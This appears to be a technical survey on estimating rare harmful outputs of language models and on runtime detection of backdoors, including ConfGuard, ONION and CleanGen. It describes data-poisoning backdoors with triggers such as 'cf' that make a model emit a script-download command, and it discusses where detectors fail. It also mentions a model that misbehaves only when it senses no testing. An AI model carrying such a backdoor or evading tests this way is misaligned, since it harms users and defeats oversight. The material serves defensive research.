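The researchers run the chain at several values of $b$ and combine all the samples with MBAR, a method from computational chemistry that calculates how much each value of $b$ distorted the distribution. The original model's probabilities cancel in this calculation, so the method can work on a model whose token probabilities are hidden, as long as the tester can supply the beginning of a response and have the model continue it.

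They applied it to a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, generating about 400 million tokens per score. It estimated probabilities for stories so hard to read that ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens never produced them. Some of these stories were largely the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times, to which the model gave a fairly high probability once the repetition had started. For the smallest estimates, the researchers trust only the order of magnitude, because doubling the length of the chains changed some of them by nearly their own size.

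A chain needs a score that rises gradually on the way to the event, and even then it may never reach the event. Yang and colleagues ran the method on five of their token events, using the token's log-probability as the score and 1.38 times as much compute as their own method, Iterative Unalignment. The chain estimated an event with a probability of $6.2 \times 10^{-4}$ almost exactly and one of $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ as $7.4 \times 10^{-6}$. It found no hits for the three rarer events, although the researchers had applied the usual convergence check. Iterative Unalignment came within a factor of two on all five. The comparison used one fixed set of $b$ values, so tuning them for each event might have helped the chain.

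### Why the estimates usually come out too low

An unbiased estimate is right on average, but almost every run can give an estimate that is too low. Suppose a model's harmful answers to a request are all either numbered lists or stories, and each kind has a total probability of 0.00005, so the probability of a harmful answer is 0.0001. A proposal model writes harmful lists in 20 percent of its responses but harmful stories in only one of every 100,000. Each harmful list has a weight of 0.00005/0.2 = 0.00025, and each harmful story has a weight of 0.00005/0.00001 = 5.

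| Result of 500 samples | Chance | Estimate | ESS of the hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 lists, no story | 99.5% | 0.00005 | 100 |
| About 100 lists, one story | 0.5% | 0.01005 | 1.01 |

The average of the two estimates, weighted by their chances, is the true value, 0.0001. But 199 runs out of 200 give half the true value, and the other gives 100 times the true value. If the harmful stories made up nearly all of the probability, the usual estimate would be too low by a much larger factor.

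The ESS is perfect in the runs that miss the stories and very low in the one run that finds them. A low ESS reliably indicates that a few responses dominate the estimate, but a high ESS shows only that the observed hits have similar weights. It can't reveal a kind of response that never appeared. The weighted ensemble with random groups had by far the highest ESS in the story test, but 91.2 percent of its runs gave zero.

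Long responses make dominant weights more likely, because a weight is a product over tokens. If the original model gives each token of a 300-token response a probability 5 percent higher than the proposal does, the weight is $1.05^{300}$, or about two million. A single judge error can also dominate the estimate. A refusal that the proposal generates a tenth as often as the original model does has a weight of 10, so wrongly marking one refusal as harmful would add 10/500 = 0.02 to a 500-sample estimate that should be 0.0001.

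The usual measure for comparing methods, relative squared error, can hide estimates that are too low. It is defined as $(\hat{p}/p - 1)^2$, which is at most 1 for any underestimate but 81 for an estimate ten times too high. Yang and colleagues found that this measure showed the largest improvement over ordinary sampling for the token they estimated worst, whose probability they nearly always underestimated. They recommend $|\log_{10}(\hat{p}/p)|$ instead, which is 1 for an estimate ten times too high or too low and infinite for an estimate of zero.

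A high estimate is more informative than a low one. If a method is unbiased and never gives negative values, it has at most a 10% chance of giving an estimate ten or more times the true probability, because otherwise its average estimate would exceed the true probability. An estimate of 0.001 is therefore good evidence that the true probability is above 0.0001. Underestimates have no similar limit, so an estimate of 0.00001 doesn't rule out a true probability of 0.001.

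Ordinary sampling is still the safest way to set an upper limit. If a million ordinary responses contain no hits, the probability is below about 3 in a million with 95 percent confidence, ignoring judge error. Claims about rarer events depend on the proposal or the grouping covering every important way the event can happen. A tester can look for gaps by repeating the estimate with very different proposals. The tester can also widen the event until it is common enough to count, then check that the method gets that probability right. It also helps to publish the estimates from separate runs and the share of each that comes from its largest weight.

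## Estimating how often a rare output occurs across many inputs

A deployed chatbot receives millions of different inputs, and a failure may depend more on the input than on which response the model samples. Suppose one input in ten million makes a model write something dangerous every time. A tester who picks a single input will almost certainly pick a harmless one, so even a perfect estimate of the probability of dangerous output on that input won't show how common the failure is. To find that out, the tester has to vary the input.

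Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study a simple version of this problem. They draw an input $x$ at random from a distribution $D$, let the model pick its most likely next token $g(x)$, and ask how often that is a chosen target token $t$:

$$p = P_{x \sim D}\big[g(x) = t\big]$$

Wu and Hilton mainly worry about a model that behaves well in training but badly on inputs that almost never appeared there. Such inputs can become common later, for instance because attackers look for them. In the hardest case, the model misbehaves only when it detects no signs that it is being tested.

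### The benchmark

Wu and Hilton used three small models with 1, 2 and 4 layers (a layer is one round of processing, and large models have dozens). They defined eight kinds of random input, each 21 to 34 tokens long. One consists of hexadecimal characters, another of English words, and another of Python code that always ends in a colon. They drew each token independently, apart from a few fixed ones, so the English inputs are incoherent strings of words.

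To get the true probabilities, they ran each model on $2^{32}$ inputs of each kind, about 4.3 billion, and counted how often each token came out on top. They then chose 256 target tokens per model and input kind with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. (For hexadecimal inputs, the two larger models had only 159 and 135 such tokens, so they used them all.)

Each estimation method could run the model about $2^{16}$ (65,536) times. With that budget, simple counting has a 99.3 percent chance of finding no hits for a target with a probability of one in ten million.

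### Two ways to search for inputs

Two of the four methods apply importance sampling to inputs instead of responses. They draw inputs from an altered distribution in which the target output is more common.

Independent token gradient importance sampling (ITGIS) alters each position of the input separately. It uses gradients, which approximate how much the target's logit would change if a different token stood at a given position. If $p_i(v)$ is the original probability of token $v$ at position $i$ and $s_i(v)$ is its average gradient, the new probability is

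$$q_i(v) \propto p_i(v)\, e^{s_i(v)/T}$$

where $T$ controls how strongly the method favours helpful tokens. At $T = 1$, a token that scores 3 points above another gains on it by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20. The method draws 256 batches of 256 inputs and updates the scores after each batch. It can miss combinations, such as a target that wins only when the last two input tokens are identical.

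Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (MHIS) builds a Markov chain like the one Dorman and colleagues use, but one that moves through inputs instead of responses. At each step, it uses the gradient to propose a new token for one position. In the long run, each input $x$ appears with a frequency proportional to $p(x)\,e^{M_t(x)/T}$, where $M_t(x)$ is the target's logit. This logit depends on the whole input, so the chain can find combinations of tokens that ITGIS misses.

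Both methods have to find at least one input that actually produces the target. If they don't, their estimate is zero.

### Extrapolating from the model's activations

The other two methods don't need any hits. A model reduces each input to a list of numbers called activations (512 in these models), then computes its logits from them. Both methods collect activations from ordinary inputs and use them to estimate how often activations would give the target the highest logit.

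Gaussian logit difference (GLD), the simpler of the two, measures how far the target's logit is below the highest logit on each input and fits a bell curve to these gaps. The curve's tail gives an estimate of how often the target would have the highest logit.

Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) combines parts of different samples:

1. **Sample.** Run the model on $n$ random inputs and save each activation vector $v$.
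2. **Whiten.** Compute $u = A^{-1}(v - \mu)$, where $\mu$ is the mean of the vectors and $AA^\top$ is their covariance matrix. The coordinates of $u$ have mean 0 and variance 1, and are uncorrelated.
3. **Choose a direction.** Let $S$ be the region of vectors $u$ for which the target has the highest logit. Find the shortest vector in $S$ and call its direction $d$. If the activations followed a bell curve, this vector would be the most likely one in $S$.
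4. **Split.** Divide each $u$ into a part $a$ along $d$ and a remainder $b$.
5. **Recombine.** Pair every $a$ with every $b$, including those from different inputs, and compute the share of pairs that fall in $S$:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\#\big\{(i,j) : a_i + b_j \in S\big\}$$

With 65,536 samples there are about 4.3 billion pairs, enough to detect an event with a probability of one in a billion. For each $b$, the values of $a$ that put the sum in $S$ form a single interval, so the program can sort the $a$ values once and look up how many lie in that interval instead of checking every pair.

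Ignoring the scaling, suppose four inputs give values of $(a, b)$ equal to (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), and the model produces the target when $a + b$ exceeds 3. None of the four inputs produces the target. Pairing every $a$ with every $b$ gives 16 combinations, one of which has $a = 2$ and $b = 2$, so the estimate is 1/16. But in all four real samples, one value is zero whenever the other is large. If that holds for all inputs, the model never produces the target and the estimate is far too high. Whitening removes correlation, but the method assumes independence, which is a stronger condition.

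How much recombining helps also depends on the split. For bell-shaped activations, Wu and Hilton calculate that QLD needs only about $1/\sqrt{p}$ samples if both parts contribute equally to the target's success. For a probability of one in a billion, that is about 32,000 samples, compared with about 100,000 if $b$ matters twice as much as $a$, and a billion, the same as counting, if only one part matters. The choice of direction in step 3 matters because $b$ covers 511 of the 512 dimensions, so most directions would leave $a$ with almost no influence.

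### Search came out ahead

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, a proper scoring rule that depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate:

$$D = \frac{p}{\hat{p}} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - 1$$

A perfect estimate has a loss of 0. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.40, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.70. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first passed each method's estimates through a curve, $a\hat{p}^{\,c} + b$, fitted to the true probabilities of the other target tokens. These are the average losses over the eight kinds of input:

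| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both search methods did better than both extrapolation methods at every model size. MHIS had the clearest lead on the 4-layer model, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models. Results also varied by type of input. On the 4-layer model, MHIS did better than ITGIS for Python code ending in a colon (1.17 against 2.13) but worse for Spanish words (2.19 against 1.66).

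None of the methods is precise. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high, and that loss was measured after a correction that used the true probabilities. QLD improved with many more samples, but it stopped improving while it was still worse than the searches, so its main problem is the independence assumption rather than a shortage of data.

Wu and Hilton still think extrapolation is worth developing, because search cannot work in some cases. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any input into 256 bits that look random, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen result. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a search for one particular hash would find nothing and give an estimate of zero. Treating the bits as coin flips gives a good estimate of $2^{-256}$, or about $10^{-77}$. A model could similarly have a real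 failure that is practically impossible to find by search.

Extrapolation might also help prevent failures, because developers could train a model to lower its estimated probability of misbehaving. If the estimate comes from a search method, this amounts to adversarial training, which finds bad inputs and trains on them. Extrapolation could in principle reduce failures even when nobody has found an input that causes them.

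### Multilevel splitting on activations

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tried another kind of extrapolation on the same benchmark. Their method, GA-AMLS, breaks one very small probability into a chain of moderate ones. It scores an activation vector by the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the target wins when the score $s$ reaches 0. For rising thresholds $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$ (with $L_0 = -\infty$),

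$$P(s \geq 0) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(s \geq L_k \mid s \geq L_{k-1})$$

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect and whiten activations from 65,536 ordinary inputs, and choose a simple distribution to stand in for them.
2. Start with 2,000 of these vectors and set the first threshold so that 40 percent of them pass.
3. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move each vector through 900 small random steps that follow the chosen distribution, rejecting any step that would take it below the threshold. This spreads out the copies.
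5. Raise the threshold and repeat until it reaches 0, then multiply the shares that passed.

Since $0.4^{23}$ is about $7 \times 10^{-10}$, about 23 rounds are enough to reach events rarer than one in a billion. The method resembles weighted ensemble sampling, but it works on activation vectors instead of partly written responses.

Under ideal conditions, the estimate would be unbiased for the chosen distribution, which only approximates the model's own. Parulekar and Liu treat the whitened coordinates as independent, so their method still partly shares QLD's weakness. They also give each coordinate heavier tails than a bell curve, which greatly reduced severe underestimates in their test of 12 targets with hexadecimal inputs and the 2-layer model. Only one estimate was at least 1,000 times too low with their standard setting, compared with 11 with a bell curve. Some of the vectors the method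 reaches may also not correspond to any possible input.

### The best estimator depends on the cost of underestimates

Parulekar and Liu object to the curve that Wu and Hilton fitted before scoring, because a tester who knew the true probabilities would have no need for an estimate. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero:

$$L = p^{\alpha-2}\int_{p}^{\hat{p}} (t - p)(t + \varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

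The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes overestimates relative to underestimates. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, $\alpha = 2$ gives the Itakura–Saito loss. At $\alpha = 1.5$, an estimate $m$ times too high and one $m$ times too low have the same loss, $2\sqrt{m} + 2/\sqrt{m} - 4$.

Suppose the true probability is one in ten million. One method overestimates it by a factor of 100, and another underestimates it by a factor of 10.

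| Estimate | Loss at $\alpha = 1.5$ | Loss at $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times too high | 16.2 | 3.6 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |

The second estimate is better if errors in both directions matter equally. The first is better if underestimates are more costly. The same reversal happened on the benchmark:

| Method | $\alpha = 1.5$: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | $\alpha = 2$: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
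|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS | 17.3 | 50.8 | 27.6 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,550 |
| QLD | 67.3 | 53.7 | 47.0 | 7.9 | 2,020 | 857 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

When overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, GA-AMLS does best on the 1-layer and 4-layer models and roughly ties with QLD on the 2-layer model. At $\alpha = 2$, underestimates are penalized much more, and QLD does best on all three models because it tends to overestimate. An estimate 1,000 times too low then has a loss of about 990, compared with 5.9 for one 1,000 times too high, so a few severe underestimates can dominate an average.

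For decisions about releasing a model, QLD's errors are usually safer because overestimates mainly lead to extra checking. If avoiding false alarms matters more, GA-AMLS is the better choice. GA-AMLS takes 300 to 400 times as long per target as QLD, so also running QLD as a check adds almost no time.

The search methods come last here but came first for Wu and Hilton, probably mostly because Wu and Hilton's fitted curve replaced the searches' many zeros with a sensible small number. In the new scoring at $\alpha = 1.5$, a zero has a loss of about 330 when the true probability is one in ten million. This may be too harsh on the searches, because a tester who gets a zero knows that the search failed and can try something else, whereas nothing warns the tester when a QLD estimate is 1,000 times too high. Parulekar and Liu also improved QLD's results by fixing a bug in the published program.

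The comparison is least reliable for the rarest targets. At a probability of one in a billion, even 4.3 billion inputs produce only about four hits, so the "true" probability has a standard error of 48 percent. GA-AMLS still did better than QLD on targets with at least 50 but fewer than 2,000 hits, whose counts are more reliable. On targets with more than 2,000 hits (a probability above about one in two million), QLD did better on the 2-layer and 4-layer models.

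All this evidence concerns single tokens, random strings and tiny models. Nobody has shown that these methods work for harmful answers to realistic prompts.

### Forecasting the worst query from a small test

Jones and colleagues use a different method, which works on large models and realistic prompts. They measure the probability that each test query elicits a bad response, then forecast the highest such probability among the queries in a much larger deployment. The forecast can reveal a risk even if no test query has yet produced a bad response.

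They convert each query's probability $p$ into a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with $p$ and can be any real number, so a straight line through the scores can't lead to a probability above 1. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. The central assumption is that among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0$$

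The assumption comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of this maximum approaches one of three types. Jones and colleagues call their approach the Gumbel-tail method because one of these types, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail of this shape.

Let $Q(n)$ be the score that one query in $n$ exceeds. By definition $S(Q(n)) = 1/n$, and therefore

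$$-\log n = a\,Q(n) + b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

Converting back gives the forecast probability, $e^{-e^{-Q(n)}}$. Jones and colleagues' paper prints $\log n - b$ in the last formula, apparently a sign error. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) has $\log n + b$.

Suppose in a test, one query in 100 has a probability of at least 0.001 and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.01. These two probabilities have scores of −1.93 and −1.53, and the line through the two points has $a = -5.68$ and $b = -15.58$.

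| One query in | $-\log p$ | Score $\psi$ | Probability $p$ | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 | measured |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | −1.53 | 0.01 | measured |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | −1.12 | 0.046 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | −0.72 | 0.13 | forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides $-\log p$ by 1.5. With the wrong sign on $b$, the forecast for one query in 100,000 would be 0.99 instead of 0.13. This error is easy to catch by checking whether the formula gives the measured 0.001 at $n = 100$.

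The line also shows how common dangerous queries are. A probability of 0.5 has a score of $\psi = 0.37$, which makes $e^{a\psi + b}$ about $2 \times 10^{-8}$, so roughly one query in 47 million would produce the behaviour at least half the time.

A deployment can be risky even if no single query is, because small probabilities accumulate over many queries. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk by drawing random queries from the measured scores and the fitted tail.

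### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores. They tested the method on the queries about dangerous substances described earlier, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

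The Gumbel-tail method's forecasts had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72 percent of them were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the Gumbel-tail method.

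With repeated sampling, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. This test was smaller, with one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and at most 10,000 queries. The probabilities were also much larger, which leaves less room for errors of many orders of magnitude. When the worst probability was below 0.5 in the test but above 0.5 in the simulated deployment, the forecast correctly predicted the increase past 0.5 in 75 percent of cases.

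### When future queries differ from the tested ones

The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. This assumption fails when attackers adapt to what works or when ordinary users find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues did not test either case.

The forecast can fail even when the distribution stays the same. Schwarzer and Niekum divide its error into three parts. The first is random variation in the highest scores, which on average makes a forecast from ten scores slightly too high. The second comes from any curvature of the tail on this scale, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The third arises when the test contains no example of a rare, risky kind of query, and it always makes the forecast too low. If such queries make up 0.32 percent of the total, as in one of their experiments, a test of 44 queries has an 87 percent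 chance of missing them, while a deployment of 891 queries has a 94 percent chance of including at least one.

They tested the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word in eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The forecast was too low for all eleven. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was about 60 times too low. Jones and colleagues extrapolated much further. One likely reason the results differ is that Jones and colleagues generated all their queries for a substance from the same instructions, while real prompts are more varied.

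Angell and colleagues made a related prediction using their importance-sampling estimates. If a share $F(\tau)$ of queries have a probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries has a probability above $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. They took 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests, estimated $F$ from a random 30 percent, and accurately predicted the risk for the rest. But the random split put rewordings of the same request in both groups, so the held-out queries were much more similar to the tested ones than requests from new users would be.

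Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its tail is easier to forecast. They gave a small Qwen model a password to protect and trained it to reduce the gap between the forecast and the actual worst case. The squared error on new passwords fell by a factor of about 60, and the highest probability of a leak fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. The training needed a safeguard against making the model riskier. Without it, the forecast still improved, but the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. A form of training designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2.

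Training a model on a risk score can also make the score less meaningful. This score measured only the first token of the reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore sampled 8,064 longer replies from 4-billion-parameter versions of the original and trained models. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none.

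Someone who can't retrain the model can at least test the forecast on existing data. With 10,000 scored queries, a tester can use 1,000 to forecast the worst score among the other 9,000, compare the forecast with the actual value, and repeat this with many random splits. Forecasts that are consistently too high or too low suggest a curved tail or a rare kind of query that the smaller sets tend to miss. The test can't detect a kind of query that is missing from all 10,000.

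## Detecting backdoored responses while the model runs

Test sets almost never contain a backdoor's trigger, because only the attacker knows it. Scanners such as BAIT search a model for a backdoor before deployment. The detectors in this section check inputs and responses while the model is in use, and they don't need an example of the trigger. Most of them look for unusual token probabilities.

### ConfGuard: counting near-certain tokens

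ConfGuard looks for the near-certain tokens of a target response. The model has seen this response far more often in training than any clean example (3,000 times versus three in the earlier calculation). For comparison, Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model was extremely likely to reproduce a text that appeared 359 times in its training data.

The detector needs only the top-token probability at each step:

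1. If the probability is above 0.99, add 1 to a counter. Otherwise, reset the counter to zero.
2. If the counter exceeds 10, stop the model and flag the response.
3. If the response ends or reaches 50 tokens first, let it through.

Suppose a backdoored model has the target "Click here to claim your free gift card before midnight on Friday." Compare it with an ordinary answer to a question about Australia:

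| Step | Target response | Probability | Counter | Harmless response | Probability | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Click | 0.996 | 1 | The | 0.930 | 0 |
| 2 | here | 0.999 | 2 | capital | 0.997 | 1 |
| 3 | to | 0.999 | 3 | of | 0.999 | 2 |
| 4 | claim | 0.998 | 4 | Australia | 0.999 | 3 |
| 5 | your | 0.999 | 5 | is | 0.998 | 4 |
| 6 | free | 0.999 | 6 | Canberra | 0.996 | 5 |
| 7 | gift | 0.998 | 7 | , | 0.550 | 0 |
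| 8 | card | 0.999 | 8 | which | 0.810 | 0 |
| 9 | before | 0.997 | 9 | lies | 0.220 | 0 |
| 10 | midnight | 0.999 | 10 | between | 0.930 | 0 |
| 11 | on | 0.999 | 11, flagged | Sydney | 0.994 | 1 |

The harmless answer could have ended after "Canberra", so the probability drops there and the counter returns to zero. The target has no such point. But the alarm comes only at the eleventh token, when the model has already written most of the target. An operator who shows users text as the model writes it would have to hold back the latest tokens to keep users from seeing the target.

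The rule works because a single uncertain token resets the counter. Perplexity over the same window of tokens can average that token out, and when Wang and colleagues used it instead, the false positive rate for Llama rose from 1.65 to 5.21 percent on one dataset and from 5.27 to 11.28 percent on another.

### How well ConfGuard performed

The researchers planted backdoors in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by poisoning 10 percent of the training examples. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions, SIQA (social situations) and CQA (common sense), and a set of open-ended conversations called UltraChat. The triggers were rare words such as "cf", sentences that open with a subordinate clause, and text in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare or poetry. In the main tests, the target output was a command that downloads and runs a script.

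These are the true and false positive rates, averaged over the five triggers:

| Model | SIQA | UltraChat | CQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% / 1.65% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |

ConfGuard caught nearly all the backdoored responses and raised the average response time by only 0.4 percent, from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds.

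False positives varied much more. For Llama on CQA, the rate ranged from 0.08 percent with the sentence-structure trigger to 22 percent with the Shakespeare trigger. The highest rate was 60 percent, for Qwen on CQA with a rare-word trigger and a web link as the target. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen was trained on CQA or similar questions, which would make it assign unusually high probabilities to its ordinary answers.

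The rates on SIQA may be low partly because the answers were short. The researchers trained the models to answer multiple-choice questions with "The answer is" and the chosen option, so many harmless responses may have had too few tokens for a run of eleven. UltraChat is closer to ordinary use, but the test covered only the first 50 tokens of each response. If each 50-token stretch independently had the same 5.3 percent chance of a false alarm, ConfGuard would flag about 42 percent of harmless 500-token responses.

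Requiring a longer run, of about 14 tokens, reduced false positives on SIQA and UltraChat and hardly affected detection. On CQA, however, the detector began to miss backdoored responses once the required run exceeded 9 tokens.

### Looking for strange inputs

An older approach examines the input instead of the response. A rare trigger word is out of place in an ordinary sentence, so it should raise the input's perplexity under a normal language model. Wang and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, flagging any input whose perplexity was more than three standard deviations above the mean for a clean dataset. This method can flag harmless inputs with unusual wording and miss triggers that read fluently.

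*ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) looks for individual words that don't fit. It deletes each word in turn and measures how much the perplexity falls. For example, "Which planet cf has the most moons?" might have a perplexity of 300, which falls to 80 when "cf" is deleted but stays above 250 when any other word is. ONION therefore removes "cf" and gives the model the cleaned question. Wang and colleagues counted this as detection if the model's response then changed from malicious to harmless.

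*RAP* (2021) reports that ONION worked satisfactorily against rare-word triggers but failed when the trigger was a natural sentence, because a fluent sentence hardly changes perplexity. Wang and colleagues got worse results even with rare words. ONION detected 54 percent of those attacks on UltraChat, but less than 4 percent on SIQA and CQA.

### CleanGen: comparing each token with a second model

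A backdoored model gives the attacker's preferred tokens a much higher probability than a model without the backdoor does. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, use this difference to repair responses. Their method requires a reference model with the same tokenizer, which can be weaker than the main one:

1. The main model writes four tokens.
2. The reference model scores all four in a single run.
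3. For each token, CleanGen divides the main model's probability by the reference model's.
4. At the first token whose ratio is 20 or more, it discards that token and any after it, and inserts the reference model's choice.
5. The main model continues from there.

A ratio of 20 requires the reference model to give the token a probability of 0.05 or less, because no probability exceeds 1. If the main model gives "Click" a probability of 0.98 and the reference model gives it 0.001, the ratio is 980. When both models give high probability to the tokens of a harmless quotation, the ratios are near 1, so CleanGen leaves the quotation alone, although ConfGuard might flag it.

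The comparison can also work when the target has no fixed wording. Li and colleagues tested five attacks, including one that made the model favour a particular brand and one that changed its opinion of a topic. CleanGen cut the attacks' success rates from between 20 and 77 percent to at most 3 percent. The quality of ordinary answers barely changed, and generating each token took 1.3 times as long on average. The defence still worked when a different attacker had planted a backdoor in the reference model, but the researchers warn that it could fail if both models contain the same backdoor.

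CleanGen replaced fewer than 5 percent of the tokens in harmless responses. That rate is acceptable for repairing responses but too high for a detector that flags any response with a suspicious token. If 2 percent of the tokens in harmless responses are suspicious, such a detector would flag 87 percent of harmless 100-token responses. The share of suspicious tokens isn't a reliable signal either, because in an attack that inserted one short command into generated code, CleanGen replaced fewer tokens in backdoored responses than in harmless ones.

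To use CleanGen as a detector, Wang and colleagues compared each original response with the repaired version and flagged it if the two differed enough in meaning. Here are the true and false positive rates of all four methods for Llama:

| Method | SIQA | UltraChat | CQA | Time, no detector = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input perplexity | 88.9% / 53.0% | 54.3% / 15.0% | 89.8% / 63.4% | 1.35 |
| ONION | 3.9% / 9.9% | 19.5% / 3.2% | 5.1% / 6.4% | 2.02 |
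| CleanGen | 94.5% / 16.3% | 71.0% / 2.4% | 80.3% / 54.4% | 2.42 |
| ConfGuard | 99.4% / 1.65% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% | 1.004 |

CleanGen's high false positive rate on CQA probably comes from ordinary differences between the two models. A stronger model may give a correct but obscure name a probability of 0.90 where the weaker reference model gives it 0.02. The ratio is 45, so CleanGen replaces the correct name with the reference model's prediction. The test also favours ConfGuard, because every target was a fixed string.

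### What a 1.65 percent false positive rate means in use

Half of the inputs in Wang and colleagues' tests contained a trigger. In real use, triggers are likely to be much rarer. If a share $b$ of inputs produces a backdoored response, the number of false alarms for each true one is

$$\frac{\text{FPR}\,(1-b)}{\text{TPR}\;b}$$

If 1 input in 10,000 contains a working trigger and ConfGuard performs as it did for Llama on SIQA, 10,000 inputs will produce on average 0.994 true alarms and 9,999 × 0.0165 = 165 false ones. That is about 166 false alarms for each true one, so 0.6 percent of alarms are real. With the UltraChat rates, the ratio would be about 531 to 1.

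The ratio of false alarms to true ones depends heavily on the kind of trigger. Wang and colleagues describe attackers who choose a common word, such as a politician's name, to mislead ordinary users. If 1 input in 100 contains the trigger, there are only 1.6 false alarms for each true one. A rare word that only the attacker types could appear in far fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs, and nearly every alarm would then be false.

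If 1 in 10,000 responses is backdoored, a detector needs a false positive rate of about 0.01 percent to get one false alarm per true alarm. The published tests are too small to show that any detector achieves this. SIQA has 1,950 test questions, and even zero false alarms on that many harmless inputs would only put an upper bound of 0.15 percent on the false positive rate.

An operator can measure the false positive rate on its own traffic, since nearly all of it is harmless, and use that rate to choose the thresholds. It can't measure the true positive rate without examples of the backdoor. The operator can also group alarms by the text that caused them. In a million inputs at the SIQA rates, there would be about 99 true alarms, all containing the same string, among 16,500 false ones. That string would be easy to find unless harmless phrases repeat as often.

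### When the memorization argument fails

ConfGuard can detect a target only if it is long enough to produce a run of eleven near-certain tokens. *DualSentinel* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested it on short targets such as "Trump is mediocre." and found that it caught 0.05 percent of them on average. Requiring a shorter run would catch more but also flag more ordinary phrases.

The argument also assumes heavy poisoning. If Wang and colleagues used the full training sets, the target appeared about 10,000 times during training with SIQA, 4,000 times with UltraChat and 1,950 times with CQA. ConfGuard also missed the most on CQA. When the researchers varied the share of poisoned examples, detection stayed close to 100 percent on the other two datasets, but on CQA it approached 100 percent only at about 15 percent poisoning. With 1 percent poisoning, the CQA target would appear only about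 195 times, fewer than the 359 repetitions in the earlier research. The backdoor itself might then also work less reliably.

A target without fixed wording is harder to detect because the model can carry it out in many ways, so the response has branch points again. ConfGuard can apparently be adapted to some of these cases. The backdoor in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) makes a model comply with harmful requests, but only after someone has merged its weights with another model's. The researchers adapted ConfGuard to look for harmful compliance instead of a fixed string. In tests on three model architectures, it found nothing before the merge and detected the backdoor effectively afterwards. A dormant backdoor doesn't change any responses, so checking responses can't reveal it. Developers therefore need to test the merged model even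 if every component has passed.

The most common problem is harmless text that is as predictable as a planted target. Wang and colleagues tested one version of this problem by running ConfGuard on 2,000 ordinary training examples. For Llama, false positive rates averaged between 0.6 and 9 percent, similar to those on new examples. But the model had seen each of these examples only two to five times during fine-tuning, and famous quotations, software licences and standard code appear far more often in pretraining data. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, can reproduce much of *Harry Potter* in 50-token passages, each with a joint probability of at least 50 percent. This requires a geometric mean probability of at least 0.986 per token, so runs of eleven tokens above 0.99 are probably common in those passages.

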